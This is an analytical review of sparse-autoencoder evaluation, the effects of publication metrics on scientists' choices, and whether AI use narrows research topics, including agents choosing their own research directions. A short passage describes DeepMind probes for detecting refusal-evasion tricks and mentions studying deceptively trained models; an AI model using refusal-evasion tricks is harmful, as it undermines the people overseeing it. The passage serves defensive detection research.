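If the usual scores measure what a language model has learned, they should be low when it has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the parameters with random numbers, so that the models could no longer predict text, and trained SAEs on these randomized models. In many cases, especially with larger models, the features got automated interpretability scores close to those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when the model received fresh random noise in place of each word.

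The likely reason is that many features each respond to a single word. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "bridge" that is very easy to describe. In the intact models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they had become more abstract. The SAEs had captured a real difference between the models that the usual scores didn't reflect.

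In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made the SAE partly random. Each feature started with a random direction, and training could move it only a limited distance. These SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones, explaining 79 percent of the variation in the activations compared with 85 percent, and scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90 on automated interpretability. The two kinds did about equally well on a test of editing facts, in which a researcher tries, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

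"Partly" matters here, because the limit left a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, on a scale where 1 means identical. A direction can meet that limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction it has learned:

0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the explained variation fell to 58 percent and the editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. Training the directions therefore improves the scores, but by less than one would expect if the scores measured how well an SAE finds a model's own features.

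Their experiment with artificial data is more convincing, because they knew which features the SAEs should find. They created 3,200 features, combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four SAE designs on them. When some features were much more common than others, every design explained about 71 percent of the variation. But three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best recovered 43 percent. The common features account for most of the variation, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well without the rare ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use SAEs to find rare but dangerous behaviour.

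### A broader set of scores

SAEBench was an attempt to evaluate SAEs better. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored each one in eight ways, including automated interpretability, loss recovered and absorption. As they increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved, but absorption got worse in nearly every design.

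The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, in which absorption barely worsened. It learns general and specific features at the same time. It reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best designs, so a team that looked only at reconstruction would have rejected it, but it came first on five of the eight scores at typical numbers of active features.

However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped to create SAEBench, found serious faults in two of those five scores. One uses a classifier that should recognise professions but was trained on data in which, say, all the doctors are men. The test removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. When the test removed 500 features, the score fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. Even when it removed only 10, a standard setting, the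 score fell during training for two of the four SAEs Chanin followed. The other score measures whether removing the features for one category leaves other categories unaffected, and it also fell during training when the test removed 500 features.

Chanin also trained four similar versions of the Matryoshka design three times each. On many scores, a different version came out best in each round. Only seven of the 34 measures he checked reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error was also the least noisy measure, so small improvements in it are easy to detect even if they don't matter, which helps to explain why researchers relied on it.

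### Finding and steering 500 concepts

All these scores compare one SAE with another. To find out whether SAEs are worth using, researchers had to compare them with other methods for the same tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could find each of 500 concepts in a text and make a model write about that concept.

One rival method averages the activations on 72 texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on 72 that don't. This gives a direction, and a new text scores highly if its activations point that way. To steer a model, researchers add such a direction, or that of an SAE feature, to the model's activations while it writes. Wu and colleagues had a language model give the resulting text separate marks from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. They combined the marks so that a zero on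 any one made the overall score zero.

| Method | Finding a concept | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature, picked with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature, picked by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | – | 0.615 |

The concept-detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

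The concepts were descriptions of SAE features, so each one should have had a matching feature. Yet features did much better when Wu and colleagues picked them using labelled examples instead of the descriptions. Many of the descriptions were probably poor, which would explain part of the SAEs' poor results. Wu and colleagues say that automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss abstract ideas. The finding task may also have been too easy, since counting words did almost as well as looking inside the model.

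Better selection didn't help with steering in that study, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that a different procedure, which uses labelled data to choose and describe the features, brought SAEs close to LoRA. This suggests that the original result understated how well SAEs can steer. Still, prompting had scored well above LoRA, and the procedure gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they don't need labelled data.

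### Probes on 113 datasets

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets to compare probes that use SAE features with probes that use the activations directly. They expected SAEs to help most when data was scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled, or when the test examples differed from the training examples. If a few features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses them should be less likely to pick up misleading patterns.

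Kantamneni and colleagues imagined somebody who has five standard methods and picks whichever does best on a validation set. Then they added SAE probes to the choices. With plenty of good data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance on new examples fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, SAEs gave no meaningful improvement. A validation set is a poor guide when labels are bad or examples are unfamiliar, so in those cases they compared SAE probes directly with standard ones. The SAE probes did no better there either. One SAE feature identified the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, but its score dropped to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French.

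A weak comparison could easily have made SAE probes look more useful than they were. At first they beat the alternatives on 2.2 percent of the datasets. When SAE probes could use every word of the text and the rival probes saw only the activations at the last word, SAE probes won on 19.6 percent. When the rivals could use every word too, this fell to 8.7 percent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the study's two lead authors write that the same thing kept happening, although they "really wanted SAEs to win".

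Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence that more than a year of redesign did little to improve probing, though probing is only one use of SAEs, and a comparison of eight designs could easily miss a modest improvement. Their datasets have since become an extra test in SAEBench, and Chanin found it the most reliable of the tests he audited.

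### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a task that mattered in practice, and tried to detect when a user wants help doing harm. They trained probes on some of the tricks people use to get around a model's refusals, then tested the probes on other tricks. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request.

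An ordinary probe was almost perfect on the new tricks, scoring above 0.999. The best single SAE feature usually did worse. A probe with about 20 SAE features learned the training examples but was less reliable on the new tricks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The SAEs also lost relevant information. When a probe used an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones.

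The comparison was a little unfair to the SAEs, because they had already helped to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained any, so a probe could have learned to detect questions. Removing such clues made the ordinary probe more reliable too. Smith and colleagues also point out that "harmful intent" may not be a simple concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE might have no feature for it.

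In an earlier update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on SAEs. After these results, and similar ones from other groups, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They planned to study models trained to be deceptive, models that reason at length before answering, and the differences between models. They kept SAEs as a tool and still thought research on them was worthwhile, but wanted much less of it to focus on improving reconstruction.

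They suspected that the field had put too much into SAEs. Easy scores were probably only part of the reason. They thought the investment made most sense if SAEs might transform interpretability, and that hope could have attracted researchers even without scores. The scores more clearly affected which SAEs people built. As Goodhart's law describes, reconstruction stopped being a good guide to usefulness once it became the target. The correction was fairly quick, as AxBench and the probing study appeared less than a year and a half after the first of the eight designs.

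### Concepts nobody thought to look for

SAEs might be valuable even if they do worse in all of these comparisons. To train a probe, somebody has to decide what to look for and collect examples. An SAE requires neither step, so it might reveal something nobody expected. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the methods that beat SAEs on AxBench require researchers to know the concept in advance, and suggest using those methods alongside SAEs.

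The question-mark feature is a small example, though it revealed a flaw in a dataset, not in a model. Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and AI writing. One SAE feature could often distinguish the two, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million words and word fragments from other texts and found that it, too, responded most to punctuation. They conclude that the simpler method would have been enough. But they ran this check after they had learned from the SAE what to look for, so it doesn't show that they would have noticed the pattern without it. Smith and colleagues weren't sure that, using only probes, they would ever have noticed their own problem without reading through the data.

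In a fairer test, organizers would hide a flaw in a model and ask several teams to find it, some with SAEs and some without. They could count how many teams succeed and how long they take. Even this would measure only how well SAEs help teams find flaws that an organizer thought to hide.

### Goals that these tests don't reach

The tests of usefulness improved on the old scores because they compared SAEs with alternatives on tasks people might want done. But programs or language models also scored these tests, and Smith and colleagues chose a task partly because they could measure success on it objectively. If interpretability researchers now work only on such tasks, they may neglect the parts of their subject that have no score.

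One of those parts is explaining how a model works. The probe for harmful intent shows that the activations contain information about intent, but not how the model produces that information or whether it affects what the model writes. Prompting explains even less, since it scored highest on the steering test without anyone looking inside the model. If researchers were rewarded only for performance on these tasks, they would have little reason to explain how models work.

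The tests also don't measure how much a person learns. Karvonen and colleagues admit that their scores may miss the insights researchers get from studying features by hand. Researchers could ask people to predict a model's behaviour in new situations, with and without an SAE, but this would take much longer than running a program.

For safety, people may want to know that a model has no hidden goal. They then need some assurance that a list of the model's features leaves out nothing important. Tests on known concepts can't provide that assurance. Artificial data lets researchers count the missing features, but only because they built the data from a list of features. The same method can't show that a real language model is made up of features in this way. Smith and colleagues aren't sure that a model has a single true set of concepts. If it doesn't, researchers will have to argue about what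 makes one description better than another before they can score it.

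## What publication and citation metrics did to scientists' choices

SAE researchers relied on convenient scores for only a couple of years before other tests exposed the scores' weaknesses. Governments and universities have judged scientists by counting papers and citations for decades, so these counts are the longest-running test of whether easy measurement redirects research. Scientists clearly respond to them. There is much less evidence that they choose different topics as a result, partly because most studies have tracked how much scientists publish and whom they cite rather than what the papers are about.

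### Campbell's law

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. For example, people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote counts, although votes had far better safeguards. Campbell thought this was because jobs and power depended on the votes, while little had depended on the census until shortly before he wrote.

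In Texarkana, schools paid teaching contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to particular questions. In an employment office, managers rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, so the staff concentrated on those who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. The contractors gamed the measure, whereas the office staff changed which cases they worked on, which is much closer to drift in research. A scientist under pressure to collect citations can similarly game the measure by citing their own papers more often, or drift by moving to a more popular topic.

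Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal, and he wanted officials to keep measuring their programs. Governments soon measured much more. According to the European Commission, European countries generally funded state universities with a single block grant after the Second World War, and many later made part of it depend on past performance. Peer reviewers didn't have time for all the evaluation that governments wanted, and counting publications and citations took less work. Busy reviewers now like machine-checked proofs for much the same reason.

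### Australia's price per paper

In 1995 Australia added publication counts to the formula that distributed part of its universities' research money. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, calculated that one basic unit of publication, such as a journal article, brought a university about 760 Australian dollars in 1996 and about 3,300 in 2002. The formula paid no more for an article in *Nature* than for one in a little-read journal.

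Butler sorted the journals in a large scientific database into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles. She then measured how Australian universities' share of each group's articles changed between 1989–93 and 1996–2000.

| Journals | Growth in Australian universities' share |
|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | 28% |
| Second quarter | 15% |
| Third quarter | 55% |
| Least cited quarter | 100% |

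Hospitals and government research agencies, which the formula didn't cover, showed no similar change. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers. The money was small, since publications determined about a tenth of a fund worth around 5 percent of universities' operating grants. But Butler reports in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it.

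Growth of this kind can lower the impact of the average paper even when a country produces more good ones. Suppose a university publishes 100 papers in top journals, with 10 citations each, and 100 in bottom journals, with 2 citations each. The average is 6. If its output then grows at the rates in the table, it publishes 128 and 200, and the average falls to

(128 × 10 + 200 × 2) / 328 ≈ 5.1.

Total citations still rise, from 1,200 to 1,680. The university is worse off only if the extra papers took time away from something better.

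Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* argued that Australia's citation impact had declined. The country fell from sixth to tenth place among 11 countries, but it had reached tenth by 1993, which seems too early to blame on a funding formula that began counting publications in 1995. *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom, 2017) redid the analysis with longer data series and concluded that research quality had risen, and that any effect the funding had on quality was positive.

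*Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?*, a review of fifty years of such studies, reports that several researchers who responded to this reanalysis thought the data couldn't support a causal claim either way. It is hard even to say when the formula took effect, because universities could anticipate it and passed its incentives on at different speeds. A similar dispute followed a study that concluded Norway had avoided Australia's problem by giving more weight to better journals. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argues that the study's evidence contradicts this conclusion.

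Butler's comparison with hospitals and government agencies makes it fairly likely that the formula increased the number of papers. Her claim about falling impact has much weaker support. Neither shows whether Australian scientists changed topics. Their share of the papers in the least cited journals rose by between 65 and 144 percent in every field she examined, but they could have done this by splitting long papers in two or by publishing results they would once have left unpublished.

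### Italy's thresholds

Italy gave individual scientists a stronger reason to respond. Since 2012, anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor there has first needed a national qualification. In the sciences, candidates had to pass thresholds on two of three measures: number of articles, number of citations and h-index. A scientist's h-index is the largest number n for which n of their papers have at least n citations each. At first the thresholds were the medians for people who already held the post. Expert committees judged the candidates who passed.

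The counts included self-citations. Suppose a candidate has ten papers with eleven citations each and another with nine. Their h-index is 10, and they can raise it to 11 by citing the eleventh paper twice.

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect at the national level. They defined a country's inwardness as

100 × citations from the same country / all citations.

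Inwardness captures self-citations and citations within "citation clubs", whose members agree to cite one another. Italy's inwardness was 20.6 percent for papers from 2000 and 30.7 percent for papers from 2016. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.3 percentage points, compared with an average of about 3.6 in the ten other rich countries studied (calculated from the study's figures). Italy's trend changed for papers published around 2010, before the first thresholds, but the thresholds could still have caused the change because papers collect most of their citations in later years.

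International collaboration also raises inwardness, since a French-Italian paper counts as a home paper in both countries. But collaboration is unlikely to explain Italy's rise, because the published version of the study by Baccini and colleagues reports that Italy ended up with the lowest rate of international collaboration in the group. Inwardness would also have risen, without anyone gaming the rules, if Italian researchers had moved toward topics that mainly interest other Italians. Researchers can't tell this drift from strategic citation using the national figures.

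*The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) studied more than 15,000 Italian professors and found that self-citation rates rose by an average of 9.5 percent after the reform. The rise occurred in all disciplines and ranks, and its size depended on how much a professor stood to gain. Baccini and colleagues describe an earlier study by Seeber and colleagues that also found a significant increase among scientists who still needed to pass the thresholds. A general change in citation habits wouldn't explain why the increase depended on incentives.

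Abramo and colleagues warn that more self-citation isn't necessarily gaming, because researchers who know that citations matter may take more care to credit their own relevant earlier work. The analysis also adjusted for how specialized each professor was. If the thresholds led some professors to narrow their research, and specialized researchers cite themselves more, the 9.5 percent may leave out part of the effect that would count as drift.

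*The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) disputes this account, calling the rise "extremely limited". But it draws on a list of the world's 100,000 most highly cited scientists, about 2,000 of them Italian, and these scientists had the least need for extra citations. It also finds a slight tendency to self-cite among the lower-ranked Italians on the list, which fits a modest general increase better than no increase.

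The evidence that Italy's rules changed how people cite is fairly strong. The timing fits, citation practices didn't change as much in other countries, and people with more to gain responded differently. These studies weren't designed to show whether people also changed what they studied.

### China's cash rewards

Many Chinese universities went further and paid researchers cash for individual papers. *Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?* says this plausibly led people to publish more, because the payments were so direct, but notes that the studies didn't rule out other explanations. It also discusses a study by Franzoni and colleagues, who found that countries' incentive schemes were associated with more submissions to the journal Science and more publications in it. Franzoni and colleagues said they couldn't test for causality, yet they wrote in their conclusion that the incentives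 had increased competition.

China's research spending and its number of trained scientists were growing rapidly in the same years, and either could have produced more papers without any bonuses. In February 2020 the science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying cash for papers. This change could provide a better test of the bonuses' effects than their introduction, because researchers could compare universities that had paid large rewards with those that had paid little, before and after 2020. If they classified the papers by subject as well as counting them, they could find out whether the money had affected which topics scientists chose. They would have to allow for the pandemic, which disrupted some kinds of research far more than others.

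### Did anyone change topics?

The most careful test of whether researchers changed topics concerns a British system that used expert panels instead of metrics. In the 2014 Research Excellence Framework, each university chose which panel would assess its work, and funding depended on the result. Some people feared that this would push economists toward business research, because universities could submit economists' work to the business panel. The number of universities submitting to the economics panel fell from 60 in 1992 to 28 in 2014.

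*Performance-based research funding* (Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues, 2023) compared each British university with a combination of American ones that had a similar publication record from 2001 to 2008. The American universities' output from 2009 to 2014 provided an estimate of what the British ones would have published without the British assessment. British universities published more, including more in top journals, but only because they had more authors. Economics made up about the same proportion of their output as before.

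The exception was a group of universities that submitted to the economics panel in 2008 and switched to the business panel in 2014. A smaller proportion of their economics papers appeared in top journals than the comparison predicted, and their business papers did no better. Banal-Estañol and colleagues suggest that these universities may have changed their priorities. But a university that already planned to neglect economics would also have had a reason to switch, so the assessment might not have caused the decline. The study also wouldn't show whether economists changed their research questions while continuing to publish in economics.

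Metrics can also penalize interdisciplinary research. Abramo and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Ismael Rafols and colleagues, who compared British groups that study innovation with leading business schools. The innovation groups drew on a wider range of disciplines, but the top journals in a ranking that British business schools used covered a narrower range than the lower-ranked ones. The ranking therefore made the business schools look better, though a citation analysis cast doubt on that result.

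Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found a related problem in 2017. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers from 2001 tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, whose recent articles were cited less on average. These papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1 percent, but recognition came late, so a committee that looks at citations after two or three years would undervalue some of the best new ideas.

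These two studies show that a scientist could have a good career reason to avoid interdisciplinary or novel work, but not how many scientists avoided it for that reason. Baccini and colleagues list avoidance of risky topics among the effects that critics attribute to metrics, but say that until recently the evidence for such effects was mainly anecdotal.

Scientists' own accounts of how metrics affected their choices aren't reliable. *Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?* describes five historians who said clearly that an evaluation system had changed how they published, although their publication records showed no change. Interviewers also often ask how a policy affected someone's research, which assumes that it did. When interviewers in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands asked about people's circumstances more broadly, they learned that the need to win grants had much more influence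 than evaluation. The review recommends starting with a change in what a field studies and working backwards through the reasons for it. This could reveal the influence of metrics alongside other causes, but it requires people who understand the field well enough to recognise an important change.

### The case for counting

Metrics also have to be compared with what they replaced. Italy introduced its thresholds partly because people believed that poor and mediocre candidates were becoming professors. Thresholds make it harder for a committee to promote a friend with no publications, and they give people who want promotion a reason to keep doing research. Italy also required committee members to meet thresholds. Self-citation rates don't measure whether the thresholds led Italy to appoint better professors.

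Expert judgement has its own biases. Banal-Estañol and colleagues note that critics consider peer review subjective, conservative and unfavourable to unorthodox approaches. So researchers whose senior colleagues dislike their topic might do better under a system that counts citations from the rest of the world. Counting publications can also help less established institutions. In 1999 more than half of Australia's universities, particularly smaller ones, got more than the intended 10 percent of their formula funding from publications, and one got over 40 percent. The older research universities generally got 10 percent or less. When the government proposed to drop publications from the formula, the universities' representatives persuaded it not to.

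Spain had a narrower goal and largely achieved it. From 1989 it paid researchers bonuses for articles in prestigious international journals, and the number of such articles rose well above the previous trend. A later study that compared participants with a control group concluded that the increase could not be attributed to the bonuses. If the bonuses did work, though, they are an example of a measure that encouraged the behaviour the government wanted.

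### Citations and proof checks

What we can learn about Lean from the history of metrics is limited, because citation counts measure how research is received, while Lean checks whether a proof is correct. Scientists can raise their citation counts without doing new research, by citing themselves or joining citation clubs. These tactics have no close equivalent in formal mathematics, since a sound kernel rejects an invalid proof no matter who supports it.

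But a check that is hard to game might cause *more* drift. An Italian scientist who needed citations had little reason to change subjects, because adding a reference takes a minute and changing subjects can take years. A mathematician who needs machine-checked theorems has fewer shortcuts. They can prove more theorems, choose easier ones or work in a subject that Mathlib covers well. If Italian scientists kept their topics because citations were easy to game, their example is no reason to expect mathematicians to keep theirs. This is only an inference from the incentives.

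Australia's experience applies more directly. A proof either passes a check or fails, so the check can't rank two mathematicians who have both proved their theorems. A committee that wanted a number could count their certificates, but then a routine lemma would count as much as a major theorem, just as every journal article earned the same in Australia. Mathematicians could split a result into several certified pieces or produce small variations on it. AI would make this much easier than writing extra papers was in the 1990s.

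A formula from You and colleagues shows why better checking doesn't remove this problem. In their model, reviewers properly check a share q of papers and judge the rest by quick signals such as citations. The correlation between a paper's score and its worth is

1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r),

where r is the variance of the errors in the quick judgements divided by the variance of the papers' worth. If r is 3, the correlation is 0.5 when reviewers check nothing, 0.76 when they check half the papers and 1 when they check them all. Lean seems to offer the last case, but only for correctness. For novelty and importance, q still depends on how many papers people have time to read.

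A proof check gives a result sooner than a citation count does. It can confirm a theorem as soon as the proof is finished, so an unfashionable theorem doesn't have to wait years to be recognized as correct. This helps only if the work has a formal statement. For work without one, such as a new concept or a good objection, a citation count can eventually show that other researchers found it useful.

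## Do scientists and agents that use AI choose easier questions?

Research on AI in science offers more direct evidence about topics than the studies of metrics do. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares the subjects of research that uses AI with those of research that doesn't. The latest version, which Nature has accepted, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where most work on AI methods appears.

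### What scientists gain

Hao and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to recognise papers that use AI from their titles and abstracts. Tested against experts' labels on 1,320 papers, it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed papers. One of its mistakes was a paper that used the word "deep" to describe uncertainty. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of those it checked. It can't detect AI use that the title and abstract don't mention.

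Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Part of this gap probably arises because scientists who publish more are more likely to be counted as AI users, even if AI does nothing for them. If a scientist counts as an AI user after one AI paper, and each paper has a 0.75 percent chance of being one, someone with 10 papers has a 7 percent chance of being counted and someone with 100 papers has a 53 percent chance.

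A fairer comparison in the same study matched scientists who started using AI in their third year with others who had similar records up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.6 percent more papers a year and getting 24 percent more citations. These gains are far smaller than the headline figures, but still a good reason for a young scientist to use AI.

### How the narrowing was measured

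To compare topics, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. They treated each list as a point **p** in space, drew 1,000 papers at random, found their average position **c**, and measured

knowledge extent = the largest distance from any **p** to **c**.

They did this 1,000 times each for AI papers and other papers. The median largest distance was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. The largest distance depends on a single outlying paper, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, of how evenly the papers are spread out.

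They then measured whether researchers who build on the same paper also build on one another's work. Among the papers that cite an earlier one, follow-on engagement is the share of pairs in which one paper cites the other. Ten citing papers form 45 pairs, so nine citations among them give an engagement of 20 percent. Engagement was 22 percent lower for papers that cite AI research, which in this example would mean seven citations instead of nine. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without taking much notice of each other.

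These figures don't fully support the paper's summary, which says that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study. They come from comparing equal samples of AI papers and other papers, but AI papers are less than 1 percent of the total. Science as a whole would become narrower if AI papers replaced more varied ones, but not if scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to their usual work, and the comparison can't show which happened.

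Some of the difference may also come from wording. Papers that mention neural networks share that vocabulary even when their topics differ, so a program that reads titles and abstracts may place them closer together. The fall in engagement also has a harmless explanation. Thousands of biologists cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and someone who uses it to study malaria has little reason to cite someone who uses it to study plants. Consistent with this, the papers that cite a given AI paper cover a 3.46 percent wider range of topics than those that cite an ordinary one.

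### Plentiful data and easy checking

Hao and colleagues warn of more scientific activity "under the lamp post" of data-rich subjects. They estimated how much data each topic has by how often its papers use words such as "data" and "dataset". This estimate's correlation with AI use was 0.24 before 2015, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 after 2022. A topic's funding and earlier citations had almost no correlation with AI use. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in AI use between topics, and some of the correlation may be circular, since people who use AI tend to mention their datasets.

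Having plenty of data on a topic doesn't always make results easy to check, though the two often go together. If a hospital has 100,000 scans with known diagnoses, researchers can withhold the diagnoses for 10,000 of them, ask an AI to diagnose those scans and count its errors. The same hospital's records might also show that patients on a certain drug live longer, but they contain no known answer against which to check an AI's explanation. In mathematics, a search for a counterexample may need no data, yet anyone can check the result. So even if AI draws scientists toward topics with plenty of data, we can't conclude that it draws them toward work that is easy to check.

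Data supply doesn't seem to explain all of the narrowing either. When Hao and colleagues sorted topics into ten groups by how much data was available, papers that used AI covered a narrower range than other papers in every group. A preference for questions with easily checked answers might explain the rest, but so might shared software, fashion or the wording of abstracts.

The study also provides little evidence about research agents, because most of its data predate them. Only about 4.8 million of the papers date from 2023 or later. The results for those papers are in the same direction but weaker, and the AI in them mostly processed data for people who had already chosen a question.

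*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. In medicine, the range of topics widened after the release of ChatGPT and then contracted. Bao and colleagues say only that a drift toward data-rich topics is plausible. They had no comparable group of scientists without access to ChatGPT, and medical research was probably also moving away from Covid-19 in those years.

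### Novel papers in a narrower field

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*. They compared about 698,000 papers that used AI with 430,000 that didn't, across all fields from 2004 to 2024. They counted a paper as highly novel if it was in the top tenth of its field for citing journals that other papers rarely cite together. After adjusting for field, year, number of references and similar differences, AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in that group. They were also 5 percentage points more likely to introduce a phrase that another paper later reused.

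Both studies can be right, because Ding and colleagues scored papers one at a time, while Hao and colleagues measured how far apart papers are as a group. Suppose a thousand biologists each use a neural network to study the same family of proteins, and each cites a machine-learning conference alongside a biology journal. Since so few papers use AI, that combination can stay unusual even if everyone who uses AI cites it, so each paper scores as novel. But the thousand papers are close together as a group, because they study nearly the same thing.

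If this explanation is right, papers that simply apply an existing AI system should have unusual references but few new concepts, and Ding and colleagues found this pattern. Such papers were 19.1 points more likely than non-AI papers to be highly novel in their references, but only 2.3 points more likely to introduce a new phrase. For papers that adapted an AI system to a particular problem, the figures were 12.0 and 10.2 points. So part of the novelty probably comes from borrowing a method, but scientists who rework the method seem to add new concepts too. Neither study measured how difficult or important the questions were.

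### The McNamara fallacy

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI leads scientists into the McNamara fallacy. It is named after Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary who relied heavily on numbers such as enemy deaths to judge progress in the Vietnam War. People who commit it first measure what is easy to measure, then disregard what they can't measure, then assume it is unimportant, and finally assume it doesn't exist. The streetlight effect requires only the first two steps, because a scientist can work on an easy question while knowing that a harder one matters more.

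Bisht and colleagues argue that machine learning needs a number to improve and usually a lot of data in a convenient form, so projects that use it tend toward problems that have both. This is close to Wei's verifier's law, extended from what AI can learn to what scientists choose to study. They add that scientists now often start with a powerful tool and look for problems that suit it, instead of starting with what people need and building a tool for that.

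Their example is the search for a solid material to carry lithium ions inside a battery. AI systems such as MatterGen can propose materials with almost any property a user specifies. But a good battery material has to conduct ions well, remain stable where it touches other parts of the battery, and be practical to manufacture. A team that wants a measurable improvement may choose conductivity. If the main obstacle is manufacturing, better conductivity won't help much, so someone who knows the field has to identify the main obstacle before the AI starts work.

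The example shows how the mistake could happen, but the only large-scale evidence Bisht and colleagues offer for it is Hao and colleagues' study, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. That study also recorded only which areas scientists work in, so it gives no evidence that they have come to believe the unmeasured problems are unimportant.

Bisht and colleagues largely exempt mathematics from their criticism because proof assistants give AI systems feedback within seconds, though this feedback doesn't help with choosing which theorem to prove.

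### Agents that choose their own directions

A scientist who uses AI to analyse data still picks the question, so an agent that picks its own gives a more direct test. In Du and Chung's environment, Station, six agents chose their own directions, ran experiments and wrote papers for one another over 300 rounds. They tended to improve a network's memory when they were supposed to explain it. To discourage early changes of direction, a supervisor agent held each of the others to its chosen direction for at least 60 rounds, but was not allowed to suggest directions. For the same reason, each agent had to review its own work every 50 rounds as an outside expert would.

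The table shows the share of findings from three published papers that Station and two other systems rediscovered in Du and Chung's tests. The other systems had at least as much time for experiments as Station did.

| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a puzzle-playing AI plan ahead? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
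| How does a network keep track of time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

(The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover three different language models.)

The second question shows most clearly where the agents stopped. The original paper found that a model's outputs after one text can be approximated by combining its outputs after other texts, that the same combinations work for different continuations, and that they can be used to predict or generate text. Station recovered all of the findings about the basic pattern and 93 percent of those about reusing the combinations across continuations, but only 19 percent of those about applications. The other systems rarely got past the basic pattern. Du and Chung see this as a stronger streetlight effect. It could also mean that the later findings are harder for anyone to reach, since each depends on the one before.

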